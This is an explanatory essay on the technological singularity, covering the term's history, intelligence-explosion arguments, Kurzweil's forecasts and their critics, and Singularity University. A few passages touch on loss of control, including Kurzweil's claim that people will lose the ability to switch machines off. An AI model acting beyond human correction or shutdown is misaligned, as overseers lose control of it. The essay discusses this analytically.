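# The technological singularity: what the idea claims and how it is used in debates about AI safety

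## What the word singularity means in talk about technology

The technological singularity is a supposed future point or period of technological change so fast or so deep that human affairs would not continue as before. Most people who use the term expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause the change, though *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) also lists robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the building of devices at the scale of molecules. Writers disagree about what the term means. Some use it for a period of very rapid but orderly progress, others for the arrival of a machine more intelligent than its makers, and others for a limit past which nobody can forecast anything.

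The worry that machines might come to reason better than people is older than the computer. Anders Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, finds it in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Writers on technology later borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics.

### A word from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down. The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil uses the standard example of one divided by x in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*. When x is 1, the answer is 1. When x is 0.1, the answer is 10, and at 0.000001 it is a million. As x approaches zero, the answer grows without limit, and at zero there is no answer, because dividing by zero has no meaning. If x is the time left until some date, one divided by x describes a quantity that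 becomes infinite on that date.

Physicists use the word for places where general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives similar results. When a massive star collapses into a black hole, the theory predicts that its matter ends up at the centre, in zero volume and at infinite density. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes such a singularity as a breakdown in the geometrical structure of space and time. The centre is surrounded by the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns, not even light. People who write about technology often confuse the horizon with the singularity. The horizon has a finite size, as Kurzweil points out, and any force that could be measured there is also finite. An article from the Long Now Foundation, an American organisation that promotes long-term thinking, quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking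 on the centre, where "our ability to predict the future would break down".

Writers on technology took the steepening curve from mathematics and the failure of prediction from physics, but most of them do not claim that anything becomes infinite. Kurzweil says explicitly that growth rates will stay finite, however extreme they look to the people living through them. Sandberg (2009) complains in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that the name has led critics to dismiss the idea as unphysical because they assume it must involve a real infinity. The complaint is fair, because an argument against infinite growth does not refute a prediction of very fast but finite growth. Still, the name suggests a single date and a sharp break, which makes it an awkward choice for writers who expect neither.

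The image of the event horizon combines the claims that nobody outside can see in and that nobody inside can get out. Applied to technology, the first means that people cannot forecast what comes after the singularity and the second means that they cannot reverse it, and a person can believe either without the other.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of the word for technological change is in an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a fellow mathematician and a pioneer of computing, about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human life as we know it could not continue. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point at which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. Ulam's one sentence about the conversation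 is not enough to tell whether von Neumann meant the term in that sense.

In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism he called an "intelligence explosion". He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers spells out the key step in *The Singularity* (2010). If people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, it will be better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the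 last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge quotes this passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993).

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the word to the creation of superhuman intelligence. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to an interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*. In January 1983 he wrote in the magazine *Omni* that creating greater intelligences would be as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In a 1993 essay, he treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity and remarked that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking only of ordinary progress.

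Kurzweil's 2005 book shifted the emphasis back to progress in general. He defined the singularity as a future period in which technology advances so fast, and affects people so profoundly, that it changes their lives for good, and he expected it to result from a long exponential trend.

### Three schools and nine meanings

The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was frustrated that people mixed different meanings of "singularity". In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he sorted these meanings into three schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

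The core claim of the accelerating change school, which Yudkowsky associates with Kurzweil, is that intuition misleads people about the future. They expect the coming decades to bring roughly as much change as past ones did, but technological change builds on itself and speeds up. Vinge's event horizon school holds that human brains have produced all technological progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the present. The intelligence explosion school, to which Yudkowsky assigns Good and himself, focuses on a feedback loop. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence also raises the capacity to make the next such technology.

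Anyone can hold all three core claims at once, and Yudkowsky thinks that they support one another. His quarrel is with people who hold all three strong claims:

- Accelerating change: technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can date future inventions with fair precision.
- Event horizon: to know what a superhuman mind would do, a person would have to be at least as clever, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable.
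- Intelligence explosion: each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process surges upward, not necessarily along any smooth curve, until it meets physical limits.

Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions for 2099. An event-horizon thinker must object that nobody can predict what such a mind will do, while an intelligence-explosion thinker must object that progress would outpace the old trend, because minds running at the speed of transistors would then be doing the research. Yudkowsky does not work through how these two views conflict with each other, but the claim that intelligence will keep rising to the physical limits is itself a prediction about what lies beyond the horizon.

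Kurzweil avoids part of the charge by weakening two of the claims. He finds it "difficult, although not impossible" to look beyond the event horizon, which leaves room for forecasts. He also expects machines to improve their own designs in an ever faster cycle, but he holds that the long-run trend already predicts this. In his view, human brains would at some point become too slow to sustain the acceleration, and machine intelligence lets it continue. This position is consistent, and it turns a dispute about words into a factual one about whether AI systems that do research would keep progress on its old curve or move it onto a different one.

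Sandberg's list of 2009 is longer. He found nine meanings in use and attached proponents to most of them:

- accelerating change: exponential or even faster growth of technology, with the economy and society changing alongside (Kurzweil)
- self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of the next technology
- intelligence explosion: smarter systems make themselves smarter still (Good, Yudkowsky)
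- the emergence of superintelligence, whatever the route to it
- a prediction horizon: present knowledge gives no grip on what comes next (Vinge)
- a phase transition: a shift to a new form of organisation, for instance one in which artificial minds succeed humanity (the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the computer scientist Valentin Turchin)
- a complexity disaster: growing interconnection brings rising rewards and rising instability, until a crisis changes the rules (the physicists Didier Sornette and Geoffrey West)
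- an inflexion point: growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and starts to slow down (the physicist Theodore Modis)
- infinite progress within a finite time, which few people, if any, find plausible

Some of these are close to opposites. Kurzweil uses the word for the near-vertical part of the curve, with more growth to come, while Modis uses it for the point after which progress slows. Yudkowsky had already refused to count the inflexion point as a school, arguing that it only identifies a moment, while a thesis needs premises and consequences. Sandberg does not go that far, but he also reduces the nine to three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. The match with Yudkowsky's schools is weak evidence that the division is natural, because Sandberg cites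 Yudkowsky's essay for it, along with an earlier paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Sandberg makes two further distinctions that apply to any of the meanings. A singularity may be local, the rise of one system or small group, or global, a change in the whole economy. It may also happen on the timescale of computers, human lives or history. A singularity need not involve acceleration. Sandberg describes a case in which machine intelligence rises at a steady rate while human intelligence stays the same. The machines seem hopeless for a long time, because people notice differences near their own level far more than differences well below it. When the machines then cross the narrow human range and keep improving, their steady progress looks like an explosion.

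### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Other disagreements are about the shape of the growth curve. Exponential growth proceeds at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same time. Kurzweil illustrates it with lily pads that double in number every few days. The lake's owner feels safe going on holiday when the pads cover less than one per cent of the water, but they are only seven doublings from filling the lake. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

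In the table below, both start at the same size and take two years to double for the first time. The hyperbolic column follows a sequence that Yudkowsky published in 1996 and Chalmers quotes. In that sequence, AI systems as capable as people take over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computing speed makes these systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long.

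| Doublings so far | Size (start = 1) | Years taken, exponential | Years taken, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 3.875 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 3.996 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 3.999996 |

The hyperbolic process never gets past year four, because each doubling takes half the remaining time. It follows the one-over-x curve again, where x is the time left until year four. Chalmers grants that physics would stop any real process short of infinity, but thinks that speed and intelligence might go far beyond the human level first.

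An exponential curve has no such date. From any point on the curve, past growth looks slow and future growth looks steep, so the steep part always seems about to begin. Kurzweil therefore needs a separate standard to date his singularity, and he uses the viewpoint of people without technological enhancement, to whom change will look like a rupture. For computing, he claims a growth rate that itself grows exponentially, which falls between the two columns. Doubling times then shrink as well, but too slowly for the curve to reach infinity on any fixed date.

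### Machines that build better machines

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. Chalmers defines it as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Any such definition assumes that intelligence can be compared across very different minds, and Chalmers admits that a critic may reject this assumption. Speed alone does not make a mind superintelligent. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He also thought that enhanced human brains, or large networks of computers and their users, might become superhumanly intelligent, though most later discussion concerns AI.

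Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. An intelligence explosion, in current usage, is a dramatic speeding up of AI progress caused by this process, with years of advances packed into months or less. Recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion. If each new idea is harder to find than the last, the extra help may only keep progress at its old pace. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops by what AI improves: AI software alone, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory.

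Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. A badly aligned system can still be under control, for example when its developers notice the fault and retrain it or switch it off, so the danger lies in a system that has the wrong aims and that nobody can stop.

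### Where the views part

People who argue about the singularity disagree on four questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

1. Can progress feed on itself without limit? In an intelligence explosion each improvement has to lead, on average, to more than one further improvement, and nothing in the definition of recursive self-improvement guarantees that.
2. Has it begun? Someone who means accelerating change can say yes of almost any recent decade, while someone who means an intelligence explosion has to show that AI is already speeding up AI research.
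3. Can it be undone? Kurzweil makes irreversibility part of his definition. Other writers fear lock-in, a state of the world that, once reached, stays fixed for a very long time whatever people later want.
4. Would humans keep control, both of the AI systems and of the process that produces their successors?

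## Kurzweil's case: steady acceleration and a merger of humans with machines

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technology as a whole advances exponentially because each generation of it helps people build the next. He developed the case in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and kept its main forecasts in a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He expects an AI to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029, according to quotations in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). By 2045, he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with the machines they have made. He calls this merger the singularity.

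### Why the growth would continue

Kurzweil argues that better tools produce exponential growth and that growing budgets then raise the growth rate itself. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Their successors used computers to work out many details of the next machines, as Kurzweil points out in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), so each generation of designers starts with better tools than the last. Success also attracts money. The computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in revenue by 2005, and its research budgets grew with it.

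Kurzweil accepts that any single method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. But he argues that engineers then turn to a new method, and overall growth continues. As evidence, he plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy in 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law describes only the last of the five. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over.

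A small mathematical model underlies the claim. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a speed proportional to V. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, and so exponentially. He next supposes that spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially, and that knowledge grows in proportion to N times V. The percentage growth rate now rises along with spending, and the result is a double exponential. (The solution he prints is a slip, since its exponent grows only with the square of time, but his assumptions do lead to a double exponential.) The curve he fits to the historical data is

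calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This gives one calculation every 100,000 seconds in 1900, about 2.5 billion per second in 2000, and about 10^16 per second in 2023.

The model's weak point is its assumption that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already know. If discoveries become harder to make, growth slows. Kurzweil defends the model by pointing out that the trend survived four changes of technology. This is good evidence that engineers have found replacements before, but it doesn't prove that they will find the next one in time.

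Kurzweil also applies the law to progress in general. He estimates that its rate doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. His total follows from counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, which gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, 10,240 in the tenth, and 20,460 altogether. Nobody can check this figure the way they can check the one for computing, because progress in general has no unit.

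### The genome example

The Human Genome Project was a fifteen-year plan to read the full sequence of human DNA. Kurzweil recalls that many biochemists thought the plan absurd in 1990, because one ten-thousandth of the genome had just taken them a year, and at that speed the whole genome would have taken 10,000 years.

Suppose instead that output doubles every year. After seven years the total is only about 1 per cent, and a critic could complain that half the time has gone with almost nothing done. But seven more doublings take the total from 1 per cent to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and then 128 per cent, so the work ends in about the fourteenth year. The real project finished slightly ahead of schedule.

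The example shows how badly a straight-line forecast can fail, but progress on the genome was easier to measure than progress on other problems. Biologists knew roughly how long the genome was, and each stretch of it took a similar amount of work. Nobody knows how much work it will take to understand the brain, so nobody can say whether the job is 1 per cent done or a millionth of 1 per cent done.

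### From fast computers to human-level AI

Kurzweil estimates the brain's computing power at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. Even if the true figure were a thousand times higher, computers would reach it only about nine years later by his curve, and if it were a billion times higher, about 24 years later.

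His essay of 2001, his book of 2005 and later statements together give this timetable:

| Date | What Kurzweil expects |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Supercomputers match the computing power of one human brain |
| 2023 | $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain |
| Mid-2020s | Researchers have effective software models of human intelligence |
| 2029 | Computers pass the Turing test: in conversation, people cannot tell them from humans |
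| About 2030 | Nanobots, robots the size of blood cells or smaller, can scan a brain from inside |
| 2045 | The singularity: merged humans and machines are a billion times more intelligent |
| 2049 | $1,000 buys the computing power of ten billion brains |

Kurzweil says that fast hardware alone does not produce intelligence. His main proposal for creating the software is to copy the brain's methods. Researchers would scan the brain, work out how each of its several hundred regions processes information, and run improved versions on much faster machines. As a sign that this can work, he describes Lloyd Watts's computer model of part of the human hearing system, which could locate and identify sounds.

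Kurzweil thinks reverse-engineering the brain is manageable because the genome is small. *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006) estimates the genome at 30 to 100 million bytes after compression and concludes that the brain's design is about a billion times simpler than the brain itself. The biologist PZ Myers rejected this reasoning in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (Freethought Blogs, 2010), arguing that a genome starts a process and that the interactions that follow add information at every stage. He wrote that counting the transistors in a processor does not reveal how complex its programs are. Kurzweil had already granted in 2001 that experience makes the brain more than ten million times as complex as its initial design, but Myers's objection also applies to growth in the womb. A short genome shows that evolution needed few instructions to build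 a brain in a suitable body, but not that scientists can work out the result quickly.

Kurzweil expects computers to surpass human intelligence as soon as they reach it. One computer can copy what it has learned to a billion others, whereas a person who learns French cannot transfer the skill directly to a friend. Electronic signals also travel about three million times faster than nerve signals. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. A year would be like a millennium to them, and they would spend part of it making themselves even more intelligent.

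### Why people would join the machines

Kurzweil estimates that all human brains together perform 10^26 calculations per second, and he expects genetic engineering to change that very little while machine intelligence keeps doubling. He concludes that people who want to keep up must add machine intelligence to their own. He sees this as an extension of current medicine, in which surgeons implant devices in patients with deafness or Parkinson's disease. In his account, billions of nanobots would later enter the brain through its capillaries, without surgery. They would communicate with neurons and with one another, create virtual reality from within the nervous system, and add to the brain's hundred trillion connections. The machine part of each mind would keep growing and eventually do most of the thinking.

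Kurzweil therefore sees no sharp division between humans and machines. He writes that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological", because they will descend from human civilisation and contain its knowledge. People who refuse enhancement could live on, and the new intelligences would use a tiny part of their own capacity to serve them. He does not claim that such people would be in charge. In the 2001 essay he says that progress will get out of human control and that people will lose the illusion that they can switch the machines off.

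A merger is a reason to worry less about a takeover only if it happens early enough. If machines pull far ahead before people can join them, humans and machines will still be two separate sides. Descent from human civilisation is also a weak guarantee of good conduct, since every dictatorship in history came from it too. Kurzweil expects the new intelligences to have great respect for their biological heritage, but he gives little argument for this.

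### The dangers he admits

Kurzweil calls the singularity neither utopian nor dystopian, but warns that it will make people more able to act on their destructive inclinations. Most of his examples concern biology and nanotechnology. A routine college laboratory could soon be able to make pathogens more dangerous than nuclear weapons. If the mechanism that stops nanobots from copying themselves failed, they could multiply like a cancer and threaten both living and nonliving things. A government, an extremist group or one clever person could put trillions of undetectable nanobots into food or water and use them to monitor or even control people's thoughts.

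The computer scientist Bill Joy cited dangers of this kind in *Wired* magazine and proposed that people give up the most hazardous lines of research. Kurzweil agrees that the technologies are feasible but disagrees about the remedy. He argues that banning a whole field would deny treatment to the sick and push the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He supports narrower limits, such as a ban on devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Another safeguard would require self-copying devices to get their copying instructions from a secure central server.

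Kurzweil cites computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. Viruses do far less harm than computers do good, and he argues that people would respond even more seriously to a threat that could kill. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because security engineers learned from thousands of attacks that everyone survived, and people might not get that much practice against a lethal self-copying device. He offers less against hostile AI, where *The Singularity Is Near* recommends strengthening liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society, on the theory that AI will develop within society and reflect its values.

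### S-curves and the missing knee

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist Theodore Modis (2012) challenges the growth curves. He argues that nothing in nature keeps growing exponentially and that people mistake the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. In the logistic, his basic S-curve, the speed of growth depends on both how much growth has happened and how much room is left. Rabbits in a fenced field, for example, multiply quickly until the grass runs short.

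An S-curve and an exponential are hard to tell apart at first. When an S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential lies above it by a proportion of p/(1 − p). At 13 per cent of the ceiling the gap is about 15 per cent, which Modis takes as the point where most readers would notice it. The ceiling is then only about seven times higher than the S-curve's current level. For example, an exponential fits total American oil production well from 1859 to 1951, but production then falls further and further below it.

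Kurzweil agrees that each trend must level off eventually, but he places the limit so far beyond the singularity that it makes no practical difference. Modis replies that a series of small S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Some ceiling surely exists, so the dispute is about its height. On this point Modis relies on a rule of thumb that a process cannot seriously affect society until it has reached about a tenth of its final size. Computing breaks this rule, because governments and large firms already depended on computers in 1968, when, as Kurzweil recalls, the most powerful one in New England ran a million instructions per second. An ordinary phone is now thousands of times faster. Modis also thought that internet use in the United States had levelled off at 72 per cent of the population, but it has since risen far past that.

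Modis has a stronger objection to the "knee of the curve", the point where Kurzweil says exponential growth becomes noticeable and then explosive. An exponential has no such point. Stretching the graph's vertical scale moves the bend to an earlier date, and on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies by the same amount, the curve becomes a straight line. Kurzweil conceded in 2006 that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but answered that its effects do not. When the network that preceded the internet grew from 10,000 to 80,000 computers, only a few thousand scientists cared, but the same eightfold growth from 10 million to 80 million changed the world. This is a good reply, but it makes the knee a judgement about society rather than a feature of the curve.

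### The milestone chart

*The Singularity Is Near* contains a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". For milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, Kurzweil plots how long ago each happened against the time until the next one. The gaps shrink from two billion years to fourteen years. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points form a nearly straight line.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, objected in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay in The Technium. The journalist Kevin Drum had extended the line from the last milestone to the present day, and the extended chart put the singularity at "now". Kelly pointed out that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and it would have put the singularity in that year. When Kelly reposted the essay twenty years later, he added that the singularity will always seem about to happen but will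 never come.

Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that nobody can extend a line into the future when the time axis is logarithmic, and that the chart shows only that change has sped up. He is right about the mathematics, but this also means the chart cannot be used to predict a date, so the date of 2045 has to rest on the trends in computing alone.

Even the acceleration may come partly from the choice of milestones. Suppose a historian lists one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000, one from 10,000 and one from 1,000. The gaps are 900,000, 90,000 and 9,000 years, and they fall on a straight line. Anyone who describes recent history in more detail than the remote past will get a similar result. Kurzweil responds that he combined fifteen lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and that they all show the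 same trend. This rules out a bias peculiar to Kurzweil, but the lists could still share a bias towards recent events, since people living in the present wrote all of them.

Modis compiled one of the milestone collections that Kurzweil uses, but draws the opposite conclusion from it. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, he fitted an S-curve to the collection and concluded that the pace of change peaked around 1990. Modis also calculated that exponential growth would require more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century, and in 2012 he already considered such milestones overdue. But people often recognise a milestone only decades later, so a shortage of recent ones is weak evidence too.

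The American historian Henry Adams made an earlier forecast of this kind, which serves as a warning. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how he started from the doubling of coal output in the early 1900s, extended the trend to human thought, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini also accuse Kurzweil of treating the singularity as the purpose of the universe, since he traces the growth of order back to the Big Bang and writes of destiny. Kurzweil had answered that charge in 2001. He wrote that words such as "destiny" describe where the process ends, while his forecasts rest on economics, since customers pay companies to make machines slightly more intelligent each year.

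### Paul Allen's complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near". According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get it: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought none would succeed by 2045. He and Greaves called the obstacle to understanding the brain the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that the brain becomes harder to understand as scientists learn more, because each closer look reveals more variation among neurons.

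This objection challenges the assumption that a given effort always yields the same amount of knowledge. In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* and had not answered its arguments. In a reply quoted by Innovation Toronto, he also accused Allen of "scientist's pessimism", meaning that researchers struggle so hard with the next step that they cannot imagine the tenth. The genome sceptics did make that mistake, but this does not show that Allen did. Kurzweil's more substantial answer was that the brain's design must be simple because the genome is short, an argument Myers had objected to the year before.

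### The 2029 forecast in December 2026

Kurzweil set a demanding standard for human-level intelligence, which in 2001 included musical and artistic talent, moving through the physical world and responding properly to emotion. As of December 2026, the best AI systems match or outperform specialists in much of mathematics and programming. They have not met his whole standard, but his forecast, which many readers found extravagant in 2005, still has three years left and has become a serious possibility.

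AI has advanced by a different route from the one Kurzweil stressed. In 2005 he expected that within two decades scientists would know in detail how every region of the brain works, and they do not. Allen was right to doubt that neuroscience would advance that quickly. But his conclusion also depended on nobody building a comparable intelligence from scratch, and developers have come much further toward that than he expected by training neural networks, which resemble the brain only loosely, on enormous collections of text. Kurzweil deserves some credit for predicting in his 2001 essay that computers would be able to read with understanding by the second decade of the century and could then work through the world's literature.

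His forecasts about the human body and everyday devices have been less accurate. He expected that by 2010 glasses and contact lenses would project images onto the retina and computers would disappear as separate objects. The merger depends on nanobots that travel through the capillaries of the brain, which he expected by about 2030 and no one has yet tried in a human. Machine intelligence has kept much closer to his timetable than the technology for merging with it. If that gap persists, human-level AI will exist for years before people can merge with it, and during those years Kurzweil's main reason for worrying less about a takeover will not apply.

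## What Singularity University taught

Kurzweil also helped found Singularity University, which opened in Silicon Valley in 2009 to teach graduate students and executives about fast-improving technologies. More than 15,000 people have since taken its executive course, according to Singularity University's *The Singularity Executive Program*. The university's lecturers spent most of their time on the first half of Kurzweil's argument, that technology keeps speeding up, and said far less about the second half, that machines will outgrow human intelligence.

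### A summer school on a NASA site

The idea for Singularity University came from Peter Diamandis, an American entrepreneur who trained as a doctor and set up the X Prize Foundation, which offers large prizes for technical feats. In 1987 he and two friends started the International Space University, whose summer course brings together students from many fields. According to Popular Science's *Greetings From Future Camp*, Diamandis read *The Singularity Is Near*, wanted to spread its message and approached Kurzweil in late 2007. They held a founding conference in September 2008 at NASA's Ames Research Center in Mountain View, California. The centre's director, Pete Worden, also supported the plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* (2009). Kurzweil announced the school in February 2009 at TED, an annual conference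 of short talks.

Google became a sponsor at the founding conference and gave $1.5 million a year for some years. Other early backers included the software company Autodesk, the phone maker Nokia, the biotechnology company Genentech and the Kauffman Foundation.

Tuition was $25,000 for nine weeks. The first class had 40 students from 13 countries, chosen from some 1,200 applicants, and about two dozen had scholarships. Scientific American's *Singularity University* reported that the founders hoped for 120 students the next summer. The Kurzweil Library's *When linearity met exponential* (2013) reported that four years later the summer class still had only about 80 students and the course had grown to ten weeks.

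The school was never an accredited university, as Discover's *At the New Singularity University, Ray Kurzweil Will Train Young Futurists* pointed out at the start. It gave no degrees and set no tests or papers. In *A crash course in emerging technologies*, Gelles (2009) called it "pseudo-academic" and thought its founders wanted to make their most extreme ideas respectable. The students Popular Science's reporter met that July were more interested in starting companies than in the year 2045. Salim Ismail, the executive director, had not read any of Kurzweil's books.

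### Lectures, tracks and a billion people

In the first summer, students began with ten hours of lectures a day on what the school called "exponential technologies", such as AI and nanotechnology. They then followed a specialist track, such as biotechnology, finance or futures studies (which Kurzweil helped to chair). In the last weeks they split into four teams, and each had to plan a venture that built on existing technology and could improve the lives of a billion people within ten years.

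One team designed Getaround, a service that lets people rent out their cars when they aren't using them. In a single weekend, the team built a phone application that located the cars, unlocked them and started their engines. Another team, Acasa, wanted to print houses with a portable machine that would squeeze concrete from a nozzle. It would finish a one-storey house in two days, although it could not yet make foundations or roofs. Acasa asked for $10 million and 16 months to build a prototype and get official approval, and an audience member called both figures optimistic. The other two teams worked on disaster response by smartphone and on software for the older mobile networks common in poor countries. Getaround soon raised $250,000 and became a real business, but none of the four ventures had reached a billion people by the ten-year deadline in 2019.

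Hagel and Brown (2013), in *When the professor works at Google*, describe Singularity University as having 12 tracks and no resident professors. A part-time chair and several advisers ran each track, and 160 guest lecturers came each year, about 40 per cent of them new. In some tracks, up to 85 per cent of the curriculum changed annually. Marianne Ryan, a member of the Acasa team, told the Taipei Times (2009) that the lecturers had found a level that suited both her and classmates who were already doctors.

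Hagel and Brown admire this arrangement because it keeps the content current. But lecturers who replace most of their material every year will tend to teach recent announcements, many of which come to nothing. With no exams and few permanent staff, the school also had little occasion to review old forecasts and count how many had failed.

### Thirty steps

Lecturers used an exercise about walking to explain exponential growth. Thirty steps of one metre each take a person 30 metres. If the distance instead starts at one metre and doubles thirty times, it is about a kilometre after ten doublings and about a thousand kilometres after twenty. After thirty it is more than a million kilometres, or almost 27 times round the Earth, and half of that comes from the last doubling.

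The arithmetic is correct, and the exercise teaches the same lesson as Kurzweil's lily pads. But it gives students no way to tell which real quantities will double thirty times and which will stop after ten.

An example from a later class shows the difficulty of extrapolating exponential growth. In *The Singularity and Me*, Eklof (2018), a Unitarian minister, recalls a week he spent at the school with more than 90 executives. Neil Jacobstein, who chaired the AI and robotics track, showed them a photograph of a New York street full of horses in 1904 and another of the same street full of cars in 1917. Eklof puts the number of cars at 8,000 in 1900 and 8 million in 1920, a thousandfold rise, or about ten doublings in twenty years. Ten more doublings would have given 8 billion cars by 1940, more than three for every person alive. The number of cars followed an S-curve instead. To estimate its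 ceiling in 1920, a forecaster would have had to ask how many cars people could use and afford.

Pascal Finette, who taught entrepreneurship, offered the same class a thought experiment. If a time machine brought the novelist Jane Austen 200 years forward to the present, he said, the changes might drive her mad, but a visitor from the fifteenth century would notice few changes in Austen's England. To give someone else a similar shock, she would have to fetch a person from 13,000 BC. The story is a memorable illustration of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, but its history is doubtful, because the fifteenth-century visitor would find newspapers, steam engines, vaccination and maps with the Americas on them.

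Exponential thinking can support either optimism or pessimism about the future, depending on whether the thing that doubles is the output of solar panels or pollution. According to an essay in The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the Club of Rome, a group concerned with the limits to growth, also urged people to think exponentially in the 1970s, when they were arguing that modern civilisation would destroy itself. The school's lecturers used the same way of thinking to promise abundance.

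### Whether it taught the singularity

In 2013 *Wired*'s UK edition reported that Singularity University did not teach the singularity. In a 2016 scholarly study of the school, Margo Boenig-Liptsin and Benjamin Hurlbut wrote that people inside and outside it said it was neither about the singularity nor a university. They added that it did not teach transhumanism as such, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind.

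Kurzweil also told Entrepreneur's *On this Curriculum* that the students did not just sit around discussing radical life extension and that the focus was "on the here and now". A participant who replied to the essay in The New Atlantis wrote that most people at the school were not transhumanists and came for the mix of free-thinking people. Popular Science's reporter concluded that the link with Kurzweil served mainly to attract attention and good lecturers.

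Some of his forecasts did come up in the classroom. In a 2009 workshop that the same reporter attended, the hedge-fund manager Melanie Swan predicted a full simulation of the human brain by 2018 and thought that people might be able to back up their minds even earlier. The students nodded and kept typing. Neither feat has been achieved. Every team's final presentation that summer included a graph of exponential growth. Acasa's team used one to suggest that its machine might someday build houses on the Moon out of melted rock.

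Whether Singularity University taught the singularity depends on what the word means. If it means an intelligence explosion, or the merger that Kurzweil expects in 2045, *Wired*'s report is broadly right, since neither was the main subject of the course. But accelerating change is one of Yudkowsky's three schools of thought on the singularity, and the university taught its core claim from the first day. A reporter for the Mail & Guardian described belief in progress as the university's founding ideology.

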